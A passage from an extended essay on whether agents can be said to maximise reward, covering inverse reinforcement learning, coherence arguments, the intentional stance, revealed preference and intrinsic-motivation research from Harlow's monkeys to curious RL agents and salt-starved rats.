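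Which reward we choose matters as soon as we use it for anything else. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the problem that rewards that fit the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in new settings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a theorem that suggests the problem is general. If two rewards each distinguish between at least some policies, then either they rank all policies identically or they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Two rewards can therefore both rank pacing first but rank different behaviours second.

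Assuming a less perfect agent can make the reward easier to identify. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour if the agent also receives an entropy bonus, the extra term for spreading choices that accounted for the forager's coin toss. A robot with that bonus and no other reward would cross or stay at random, so the chance of ten crossings in a row would be 1 in 1,024. For agents of this kind, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how to identify the reward from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But this result, like Amin and Singh's, depends on knowing beforehand how the agent turns reward into action.

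### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent robots

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. At least three combinations of the two produce the robot's pacing.

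| Planner | Reward | Why the robot paces |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for crossing, 0 for staying | Crossing pays more |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for crossing, 0 for staying | Crossing pays less |
| Paces whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Reward plays no part |

Any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The robot's reward might depend only on reaching a charger, and its planner might be very bad at getting it there. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't identify its reward, because reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer with perfect knowledge of the policy can't infer the reward from it.

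Preferring the simplest explanation does not tell us which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table are hardly more complex than the policy, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the pacing into any of them. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so a sensible account of someone's goals and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

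They also argue that the account of a human being that we would accept is more complex than these degenerate ones. Their example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account has to specify how far each price departs from what the person really wanted to pay, and the behaviour alone doesn't determine that figure. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over which choices in the Allais paradox are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, while the formal part is a proof that holds only for programming languages in which the conversions are short.

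The result weakens a defence of the reward hypothesis from the last section, that people have orderly goals but pursue them badly. If the planner is unrestricted, we can say this about any goal and any behaviour. The defence supports the hypothesis only if we can say in advance what the errors look like. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some of them, because we often agree about what others want and where they make mistakes.

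The anti-rational robot is less strange than it sounds, because engineers often write programs that minimise a loss. For a bare robot, it makes no difference whether we call its number a reward to maximise or a loss to minimise. The sign matters when we have evidence besides behaviour about which outcomes are good for the agent, as we do for a person in pain. Observers can also look inside the agent. An engineer who found the map and the reward forecast inside the first section's planning robot would have evidence about the planner that no record of its movements could provide.

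### Coherence without a goal

Some researchers have tried to infer goals from rationality in a different way, using *coherence arguments*. These hold that anyone whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility is following a strategy that is worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none. For instance, someone with circular preferences, which the transitivity axiom rules out, might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. A very intelligent system would presumably avoid such losses, so we should expect it to look like a maximiser of expected utility. But looking like a maximiser may not mean that it will pursue goals, dangerous or otherwise.

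Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that such a system will look like a maximiser but denies that this implies anything about goals. For any system, we can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the system does what it would do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The system maximises that function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

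The axioms seemed demanding in the last section because they applied to preferences over lotteries. Shah points out that in a world without chance, an observer who sees only which history an agent produces never sees it choose between lotteries. The only axiom that still matters is then roughly transitivity, which the observer can satisfy by ranking the history that happened above the others. Utility functions over states of the world, rather than over whole histories, rule out more behaviour. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system must have one, and such functions leave out things we care about. The pacing robot shows the same contrast, since its behaviour could be explained trivially by rewards on moves but not at all by rewards on squares.

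Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, not a consequence of coherence. He also expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down, and simple functions tend to describe recognisable goals. His argument therefore blocks the inference from the descriptive reading of reward to the motivational one, but leaves the motivational reading open for systems that we know contain such a function.

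### What goal-talk adds to a thermostat

If every system maximises something, we need another way to tell when a goal is worth mentioning. In *True Believers*, Dennett proposed prediction as the test. To take what he called the *intentional stance*, we work out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly. As jbkjr (2021) summarises the view in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

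An ordinary thermostat passes in a small way, because we can correctly predict that the heating will come on by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But Dennett observes that the same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its "desire" about temperature in particular. If we give it several ways to sense heat, then eyes, then different ways to act, it becomes harder to make it control something else without rebuilding it. Dennett sees a gradual progression from the thermostat to us, with no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

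A lectern fails the test, because adding goals to a description of it doesn't improve any prediction. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a critical blog post, objects that Dennett is inconsistent, because if being an intentional system is just being open to successful treatment as one, no further facts should make the treatment justified or unjustified. The objection is weaker if we read the test as a comparison, where attributing goals is justified when it lets us predict something we couldn't predict from a description without them. Whether it does is an objective matter once we have fixed the two descriptions and what each observer knows.

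*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter comparison, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying "it wants food" unites this behaviour, while no single chemical explanation covers just that range. A simple thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so talk of what it wants unites nothing new. The pacing robot does no better on either test, because we had to know its policy before we could write its reward function, and "it crosses every time" gives the same predictions in fewer words.

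In a comment on jbkjr's summary, Rohin Shah pointed out that arguments about AI risk concern what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. Even if a system has behaved as if it had a certain goal in every case so far, that alone gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue. jbkjr answered that we can require the goal to predict new cases too, but conceded that we would then need assumptions about the system's internal workings to explain why it would do so.

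### The polite guest and the egoist

Economists have faced the same problem for much longer. In *revealed preference* theory, they construct a person's preferences from the person's choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are often made together under this name. The first is that choices are the only evidence an economist may use, and the second is that preferences are nothing more than a redescription of choices. An economist can accept the first claim and still think that preferences are real states that cause choices. Choices would then be evidence of preferences, much as pots are an archaeologist's evidence of how people lived.

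They discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are on offer, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices. We can restore a ranking by treating "the medium apple when a larger one is there" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" as different options. But if we can redefine the options this way after each choice, we can fit a ranking to any choices, just as we could fit a reward to any robot's behaviour by rewarding its moves.

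Several explanations fit the guest's two choices, including a norm of politeness and a wish for the host's approval. Dietrich and List advise looking for further evidence, such as new choices or what the guest says when asked. Suppose we add an extra-large apple to the original three. A guest who follows the rule "never take the biggest" and otherwise likes big apples should now take the large one. If the host then leaves the room and can never find out, a guest who only wanted approval should take the extra-large apple, while a guest who sincerely holds to the norm should not. A ranking built from the first two choices doesn't predict what the guest will do in either case.

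Dietrich and List argue that if our best theories of choice refer to preferences, we should provisionally accept that preferences are real, as physicists accept electrons. The same reasoning could support the motivational reading of reward, but only if the best available theory of the behaviour includes reward. Dietrich and List reject the assumption that the best theory of behaviour must involve maximising anything.

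Psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own good, runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose a woman gives money anonymously to a stranger. An egoist can reply that she did it for the warm feeling. If the only evidence that the feeling motivated her is that she gave the money, no generous act could count against egoism, and we learn nothing about her from it. Egoism becomes a real claim if it implies, for example, that she would be just as willing to take a pill that gave her the same feeling and left the stranger without the money. Many people would probably refuse the pill. An egoist who answers that they must get a still warmer feeling from refusing has made the claim empty again, because the only evidence for that feeling is the refusal.

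### Economic man and the behaviourist

Glukhov argues, largely from two cases, that the reward-is-enough hypothesis repeats the mistakes of economic man. He says a typical innovator can expect a financial reward close to zero, or even slightly negative, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. He also says criminals often persist although lawful work would bring them more over a lifetime. One can save the hypothesis by crediting innovators with a reward for "calling" or "personal fulfilment", but then one has to explain why so few people receive it.

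If reward means income, these cases count against the hypothesis, provided the facts about incomes are right. If reward can include anything that might motivate a person, they don't, but the hypothesis has lost its content. A modeller can also make crime fit the hypothesis without adding any new reward, by changing the discount factor. Suppose a theft brings 10 now and a job brings 2 in every period from now on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the job is worth 20, so the theft looks irrational. With a discount factor of 0.5, the job is worth only 4, so the thief is maximising reward. Whether this explains anything depends on whether the same person also discounts steeply when borrowing, saving or waiting in a queue. Glukhov's objection therefore works against rewards and discount factors that a modeller adjusts to each case, but it doesn't show that all reward explanations are like that.

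His comparison with behaviourism fits some readings of reward better than others. He matches stimuli, responses and reinforcement with states, actions and rewards. He quotes Silver and colleagues' defence that RL agents can have internal states, and rejects it because radical behaviourists also allowed for internal states but treated them as secondary to an organism's history and genes. That answers the defence as they gave it. The training reading, which explains present behaviour by past reward, is close to behaviourism. But a history of reinforcement does not describe what a robot does when it compares forecasts of reward before it moves. On the motivational reading those forecasts are causes, which a behaviourist who considers internal states secondary could not accept.

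### Three tests of an attributed reward

The cases of the pacing robot, the polite guest and the generous woman suggest that an attributed reward has content when it meets three conditions. The modeller must fix the reward before looking at the behaviour used to test it, the reward must predict what happens when the surroundings change, and it must do better than a rival explanation that doesn't use reward.

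Suppose someone thinks the pacing robot is on patrol and assigns a reward of 1 for arriving at whichever of the two squares it visited less recently, and 0 for everything else. A rival thinks the robot runs a motor routine that repeatedly drives it one length and turns it round. Both accounts fit the pacing perfectly. The engineer then puts a barrier between A and B and opens a detour through a third square, C. Under the patrol reward, the detour earns 1 on every second move and has a value of about 4.7, while pushing at the barrier has a value of 0, so the robot should go round. Under the motor routine, it should push at the barrier. Our original reward, 1 for each crossing and 0 for each stay, has no entry for moves into C. If we add one only after seeing what the robot does, we haven't predicted its behaviour.

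Suppose each account allows for a one-in-ten chance of error on any trial, and the robot takes the detour five times out of five. This result is 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as probable on the patrol reward as on the motor routine. Adding the clause "if blocked, go round by C" would make the motor routine fit the result, but the engineer can then move the barrier again. If the motor routine needs another clause for each new layout while the patrol reward stays the same, the reward unites the facts as the unity condition requires.

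Even this would be clearer evidence of a goal than of reward maximisation, because the robot might follow a plan, "visit A and B in turn", without maximising any number. To tell the two apart, we need a case where the amount of reward matters. Suppose the modeller states beforehand that each move subtracts 0.2 from the total reward, with no discounting. A patrol that brings 1 then has a net reward of 0.4 if it takes three moves and −0.2 if it takes six. A robot maximising this reward would stop patrolling once the route reached six moves, whereas one that was only following the plan would carry on.

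If the robot pushes at the barrier, someone who thinks it is rewarded for patrolling could add a small reward for pushing, but that is a new hypothesis and needs a new layout to test it. Researchers often add a novelty bonus when an animal or a machine explores without an external reward, and that is also a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

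## Curious monkeys and the addition of internal rewards

In 1950 the psychologists Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that monkeys learned to solve a mechanical puzzle even though opening it brought no food or water. They put the puzzle in the cages of eight rhesus monkeys during a two-week experiment on learning. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) recounts that the monkeys worked at it for hours and learned to unlatch it without mistakes. Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the main conclusion as "the performance of a task provided intrinsic reward".

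Clark Hull's theory of motivation, one of the most influential at the time, could not easily explain this. Hull held that everything an animal does serves either a *primary drive*, such as hunger, thirst, sex or the avoidance of pain, or a drive learned from a primary one. Hunger, for example, comes from a bodily deficit. Eating reduces the hunger, which strengthens whatever behaviour got the animal the food. A sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding too, which psychologists call *secondary reinforcement*. On Hull's theory, a monkey could find puzzles rewarding only if handling things had earlier led to food or some other primary reward.

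Two facts count against that explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. And a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating animals even when no primary reward follows. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) lists other findings from the period that are hard to explain this way. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a look out of a window. Everyone in this dispute accepted that curiosity helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether an animal explores because exploring has led to reward in its own lifetime.

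### A drive for every behaviour

The easiest fix was to add more drives to Hull's list. Harlow and his colleagues proposed a "strong and persistent manipulation drive". Other experimenters found that animals would learn a task for the chance to run in a wheel, which suggested an "activity drive".

In 1959 the psychologist Robert White objected that these additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Exploring isn't caused by a bodily deficit, and it tails off without a climax like a meal. In Hull's theory, reducing a drive is rewarding, but an exploring animal seeks novelty, which should increase the drive. If a low exploratory drive is boredom, the theory implies that animals should find boredom rewarding. White proposed treating exploration, manipulation and activity as signs of a single need to deal effectively with the environment, which he called *competence*.

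A simpler objection also applies, as it did to the egoist's warm feeling. If our only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, the drive is just another name for that behaviour.

### Adding a term to the reward

In RL the same repair takes one line:

total reward = task reward + β × internal reward

The weight β sets how much the internal reward counts. Suppose a monkey can press a lever for a food pellet worth 1 or take a turn at a puzzle that brings no food. Let the internal reward for the puzzle be 1/√N, where N is the number of turns taken, including the present one, and let β be 2. The first turn is then worth 2, the second about 1.4, the third about 1.2 and the fourth exactly 1. A monkey that always takes the larger immediate reward will play three turns, be indifferent between a fourth turn and the pellet, and prefer the pellet after that. If β were 0, it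 would always choose the lever.

The rest of the theory can stay the same, because learning algorithms work the same way whatever process generates the reward. An algorithm that learns to find food can also learn to satisfy curiosity. Barto considers this a strength, because it lets researchers plug in different accounts of motivation. Larson (2026), in *What Midas Forgot*, sees a drawback. Someone has to specify what counts as reward before an agent can maximise it, and Larson thinks the framework's apparent simplicity "conceals the entire philosophical problem" at that step. The two views are compatible, since the equation above accommodates Harlow's monkeys easily by leaving the internal reward unspecified.

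Researchers have defined the internal reward in several ways. The oldest proposals reward an agent for what it fails to predict or for what it learns. An agent with a model of its surroundings predicts what it will observe next, and the *prediction error* is the distance between the prediction and the observation. Rewarding this error leads the agent towards surprises. A reward for *learning progress* is the amount by which the error has fallen. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that an agent receives this reward for improving its predictions, not for making correct ones. A reward for *novelty*, such as 1/√N, requires no prediction and favours states that the agent has rarely visited.

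*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being where its actions make a difference. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state. I is the *mutual information* between action and outcome, the number of bits of information about one that can be gained by observing the other, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions in s. In the middle of a grid, moves up, down, left and right lead to four different squares. The agent's final square therefore identifies which of four equally likely moves it made, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are only three possible outcomes and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. Empowerment depends on the state, the environment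 and the available actions, not on what the agent chooses to do. An agent that "maximises empowerment" therefore has to move to states where empowerment is high.

### The noisy television

These formulas can go wrong in ways that the word "curiosity" does not suggest. The best-known failure involves a television showing static.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for prediction error and can look at either a maze or a screen whose pixels switch on and off at random. The best prediction for each pixel is one half, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot watches. Its error for the maze is 1 on the first look and halves with each look after that, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The maze gives more reward at first, and the screen gives the same reward on the third look. From the fourth look on, the screen gives more, so the robot keeps watching it and learns nothing.

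If the robot is rewarded for learning progress, it gets no reward from static once it has learned to guess one half, so it studies the maze until there is little left to learn. A novelty reward has the same problem as a prediction-error reward if every pattern of static counts as a new state. An empowerment reward avoids this particular problem because the robot's actions don't affect the static, so the screen provides 0 bits of empowerment.

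If the robot has a remote control with 16 channels, it can bring about 16 distinguishable outcomes. That gives it 4 bits of empowerment, twice what it has in the middle of the grid, so a robot that maximises empowerment may sit and change channels indefinitely. Belikov describes the same trap with a switch that has many settings, and compares it to people's absorption in computer games. He argues that all rewards based on information have traps of this kind and that redesigning the agent probably won't remove them.

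His remedy is to change the environment so that every action uses energy and a robot low on energy loses control of its movements. Low energy then means low empowerment, so a robot that maximises only empowerment has a reason to recharge. This proposal derives something like hunger from the pursuit of empowerment, whereas Hull tried to derive curiosity from hunger. Since the derivation can be attempted in either direction, we should be cautious about inferring an animal's basic motives from its behaviour. An animal that forages and then plays might be playing because play once led to food, or eating because food lets it keep playing.

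### Searching for a reward that serves fitness

One way to avoid choosing an internal reward to match the behaviour is to derive it from something else. Singh and colleagues derived it from evolutionary fitness. They fixed a simulated agent, a set of environments and a *fitness function* that scores the agent's whole life. Then they searched for the reward function that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

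r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent's life with reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The agent receives only r, never F, much as an animal feels hunger but not the number of its descendants.

In their first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened a box, it had one time step to eat before the food escaped, and the open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

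The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. When food was available throughout life, eating gave a reward of 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the boxes, and opening a box gave 0.2 or 0.1. In another version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. In that version, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step in most situations but −0.01 just after opening a box, so opening boxes was the best thing it could do. The agent kept opening boxes before there was any food, and had already learned how to reach them when food appeared. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, and so ate more often than an agent with the best reward function based only on eating, which mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

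Some of the tested rewards made agents play too much. These agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

Their second experiment gave a more dramatic result. A bird lived on a grid of nine squares forming three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It could see the worm only when standing on it. After each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves with a model learned from experience, but it had no memory of which corridors it had just checked. Its reward had two parts:

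reward = β_F × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is 0.5 when the bird repeats an action after two steps, and 0.99 when it repeats one after a hundred. The table shows the average number of worms the bird ate in a life of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
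|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird moving at random did. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, so the bird got stuck. The most successful bird had a reward that weighted variety almost seven times as heavily as food.

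This suggests a possible explanation for the behaviour of Harlow's monkeys that does not start from that behaviour. If animals learn from reward, and their ancestors did better when exploring was itself rewarding, we should expect animals to have evolved such a reward. But the experiments show only that the reward would be useful, not that monkeys have it. The search also found only the weights for features that Singh and colleagues had chosen, and they had included the recency of actions because they expected it to help.

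Their explanation for the internal reward is more relevant to a theory of agency. They say that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. In the boxes example, a simple reward for eating would have been enough if the agent had lived long enough to learn the best policy from it. The bird needed a reward for variety because it couldn't remember where it had looked. A bird with that memory and a correct model could have planned the same search from the reward for food alone. So two birds might search the corridors the same way, one because it finds variety rewarding and the other because it wants the worm and remembers where it has looked. Whether we attribute an internal reward to an animal therefore depends on what we think it can remember and plan. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in separating a reward from the planner that acts on it.

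### From eating to play

Barto and colleagues concluded from these results that no sharp line separates internal from external reward. They considered and rejected two obvious ways to draw one.

An animal's own nervous system produces all its reward signals, including those for food, so we can't distinguish external rewards from internal ones by whether the signal comes from outside or inside the animal. Food is also less rewarding to an animal that has just eaten, so its reward depends on the animal's internal state, while the reward of a puzzle depends on there being a puzzle in the cage. RL counts the body as part of the agent's environment, and Barto points out that this includes the circuits that generate reward, so in RL terms even the rewards of curiosity come from outside the agent.

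The other suggestion is that internal rewards are learned and external ones are inborn. The evidence against Hull rules this out, because exploring seems as rewarding from the start as eating.

They think the remaining difference is one of degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly, while play contributes through a long and uncertain chain of causes. Even sex only predicts descendants, so strictly speaking every reward is some distance from reproductive success. Barto compares the more direct rewards to applied research and the less direct ones to basic research. A scientist may not care about practical uses, but those uses still explain why a society pays for the work.

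If this is right, adding a reward for curiosity is no more suspicious in principle than adding one for food. Neither is what evolution selects for, and an animal may seek either without any thought of offspring. This also separates two standards that people can confuse when they say an animal "maximises reward". The bird that ate 409 worms succeeded by the standard of fitness, but its own reward came mostly from variety. On the training reading, with evolution as the trainer, we explain the bird's reward by the worms, whereas on the motivational reading the bird is mostly seeking variety.

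The continuum does not help us decide whether a particular behaviour has a reward of its own. Almost anything an animal does could be remotely connected to reproductive success, so modellers can place any reward they propose somewhere on the continuum.

### When an internal reward explains

We can use the monkey with the lever and the puzzle to test whether an internal reward is more than a new name for what the monkey does. If it stops playing at the fourth turn, we can choose β = 2 to fit, and if it had stopped at the ninth, we would have chosen 3. This only redescribes its behaviour. But once we have fixed β at 2, we can offer half a pellet, worth 0.5, instead of a whole one. The puzzle's reward of 2/√N doesn't fall to 0.5 until the sixteenth turn, so the monkey should play about four times as long. If it leaves after the sixth turn, either the formula is wrong or half a pellet is worth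 more than half as much to a monkey as a whole one. This test meets the earlier demand that an attributed reward be fixed in advance and predict what happens when circumstances change.

Psychologists came close to meeting that demand in the 1950s. Barto describes an experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise, who put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, horizontal stripes look much the same all the way along, while vertical stripes flicker past. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but those that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. A drive to see vertical stripes would explain this result but not that of another experiment, in which rats given a choice between plain walls and horizontal stripes shifted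 to the horizontal stripes.

Dember and Earl explained both results by proposing that animals prefer things slightly more complex than what they are used to, and that familiarity makes a thing simpler for them. This proposal could have been wrong, because it rules out a general drift from the complex loop to the simple one. It is a claim about what the rats find rewarding, and it is a better explanation than a drive named after the stripes.

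"Competence" is harder to test because it covers several things. Self-determination theory, which is influential in psychology today, treats competence as a single basic need, but an earlier analysis found four different ideas of it in the theory's texts. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) matches each of these ideas with reward formulas from RL. The examples in the middle column below apply the four ideas to Harlow's puzzle.

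| Facet of competence | What a monkey would notice | An internal reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | The latch moved because of what it did | The size of the change in things it can affect, divided by √N for the state it reaches |
| Skill use | It is using its way of opening latches | How reliably one can tell from the situation which skill is in use |
| Task performance | It is getting the puzzle open, as it meant to | Minus the distance between the present state and the goal |
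| Capacity growth | It is getting better at latches, or learning new tricks | The change in its rate of success |

These rewards lead to different behaviour, which we can't predict just from saying that the monkey has a need for competence. Suppose the monkey can now open the puzzle every time. If it finds improvement rewarding, the puzzle is no longer rewarding and a slightly harder latch should attract it. If it finds success rewarding, the old puzzle is as rewarding as before. If it enjoys having effects, in the sense of the first formula, its interest should fade with repetition even if it never fully masters the latch.

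Lintunen and colleagues use this to defend the computational approach. To write a formula, a theorist must state what the words leave out, for instance that an animal motivated by effectance must be able to tell its own effects from other changes. Formulas can also show which ideas belong together. Rewards based on learning progress fit parts of three of the four facets, while the link between, say, effectance and doing well at a chosen task remains unclear. But they match formulas to definitions, not to data, and they say that experiments on people and machines are still needed. They also work within a framework that can treat any behaviour that maximises some reward as the pursuit of a goal. The framework itself therefore rules out very little, and any substantial constraint comes from the particular formulas.

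### Building curious machines

Defenders of internal reward can also reply that an engineer can build it into a machine and see what happens. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 internal rewards in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They sorted the rewards into three groups. An agent earns curiosity rewards for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress; entropy rewards for visiting rarely seen states; and competence rewards, which include empowerment, for producing reliable and distinguishable effects. Each agent explored with one internal reward and used what it saw to train a *world model*, a program that predicts the results of actions. They then measured how useful the model was for tasks that had played no part in the exploration.

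Curiosity did best overall, but no single reward was best in every environment. In simulated bodies that sensed their own joints, many of the rewards produced models good enough to match an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance before practising the task, and many of the entropy and competence rewards were no better than exploring at random.

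The most successful reward in Craftax multiplied novelty relative to recent events by novelty relative to the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice at the game, an agent that had first explored with this reward scored 15.8, while one that started from nothing scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. These figures exclude the 5 million steps of earlier exploration, so curiosity reduced the practice needed at the task but not the total experience. This may still be worthwhile for an animal or a robot that doesn't yet know which tasks it will face.

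The experiment counters the charge that internal rewards are empty, because an empty term could not do well in one environment and fail in another. It also directly supports the training reading, since the internal reward determined what each agent explored and therefore what its model learned. It is weaker evidence about monkeys. A reward's usefulness for building a world model is a reason to look for it in animals, but we need to measure animals to find it there. Keller and colleagues cite such work on zebrafish, in which a model with two timescales of novelty reproduced both whole-brain activity and exploratory behaviour. The brain activity is useful evidence because the modeller can't match it just by rewarding whatever the fish did.

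### Planning to improve without an internal reward

Even when an internal reward makes definite predictions, there may be a rival explanation that doesn't need it. In *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning* (2025), Xiang and Gershman ask why people try to get better at things. RL models usually add a reward for improvement. Xiang and Gershman instead add the agent's competence to the state, so that when the agent plans, it can consider what it would be able to do later if it improved. They call this a *reflective Markov decision process*. Its only reward is external reward minus a penalty for effort.

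In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses a task of difficulty d and a level of effort e between 0 and 1. Success brings a reward of d. With competence c, the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−2(ce − d))), and full effort carries a penalty of 0.2. Competence then grows by 2e × exp(−(c − d)²/2), so the agent learns most from tasks whose difficulty matches its competence.

Suppose an agent has competence 10 and always makes a full effort. On a task of difficulty 8, it succeeds 98% of the time, earns an average reward of about 7.7, and gains 0.27 in competence. On a task of difficulty 10, it succeeds half the time and earns only 4.8 on average, but gains 2 in competence. The harder task therefore earns it 2.9 less now but leaves it about 1.7 points more competent, which lets it earn nearly 1.7 more on each later task. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth roughly 15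 over a long future. The agent chooses the harder task and so appears to love a challenge, even though it doesn't find the challenge itself rewarding.

Xiang and Gershman compared this agent with one that also received a reward for improving. Both agents reproduced four findings: learners progress more slowly when their tasks are too hard, too easy, never adjusted as they improve, or matched to someone else's ability. An agent that ignored the future did not reproduce all four, and neither did one that believed its competence could never change.

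Two further findings distinguished the main rival models. In a field experiment, students who received a one-time award for perfect attendance came to school less in the following month. In another study, frequent bad news about progress towards a goal discouraged people, and a reminder that they could reach it helped. Xiang and Gershman represented the discouraging goal as one that gives a reward of 100 only for tasks of difficulty 50 or more. The agent starts at 10 and gains at most 2 points a step, so it is at least 20 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward is initially worth about 0.0001, less than the effort of the first step. With a factor of 0.9, which represents the reminder, it is worth about 12. The reflective agent therefore gives up at 0.5 and persists at 0.9. Once it can reach the goal, it stops improving, as the award study seems to suggest people do, whereas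 the agent with a reward for improvement carries on regardless.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students attended less often after their award, whereas the simulated agent only stops improving and can go on collecting its reward. The result also depends on the size of the internal reward. Xiang and Gershman multiplied it by the largest available reward to make the two comparable, and they note that without this step the rival model makes almost the same predictions as theirs unless improvement is all that counts. A defender could therefore keep the internal reward by making it small, but then it would have little effect.

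The reflective model shows that striving to improve is not, by itself, evidence of a reward for improving. It removes that reward, but the agent still maximises external reward. Like the button task with a remembered colour, the model does this by including in the state something that seems to belong to the agent, here its skill.

The model has more trouble with Harlow's monkeys. In the model, effort reduces an action's value, so an agent that expected no external reward from latches, now or later, would leave the puzzle alone. The monkeys could have expected their skill to bring external reward later, which is close to Hull's explanation, with planning in place of association. But it is hard to see what experience would give a newborn that expectation. Xiang and Gershman suggest that the long-term benefits of competence may explain, through evolution, why people try to improve even when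 they expect no external reward. But if evolution has made improvement attractive to an animal that foresees none of those benefits, it has given the animal what Singh and colleagues would call an internal reward.

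## Salt-starved rats and reward derived from bodily need

Harlow's monkeys were a problem for Hull's theory because no bodily need seemed to explain their play. Rats that are short of sodium for the first time behave in a way that their history of reward does not predict, even though their case seems easier to explain because researchers can produce and measure the shortage in the body.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as strong as seawater, which rats normally find disgusting. A sugar solution followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from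 the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

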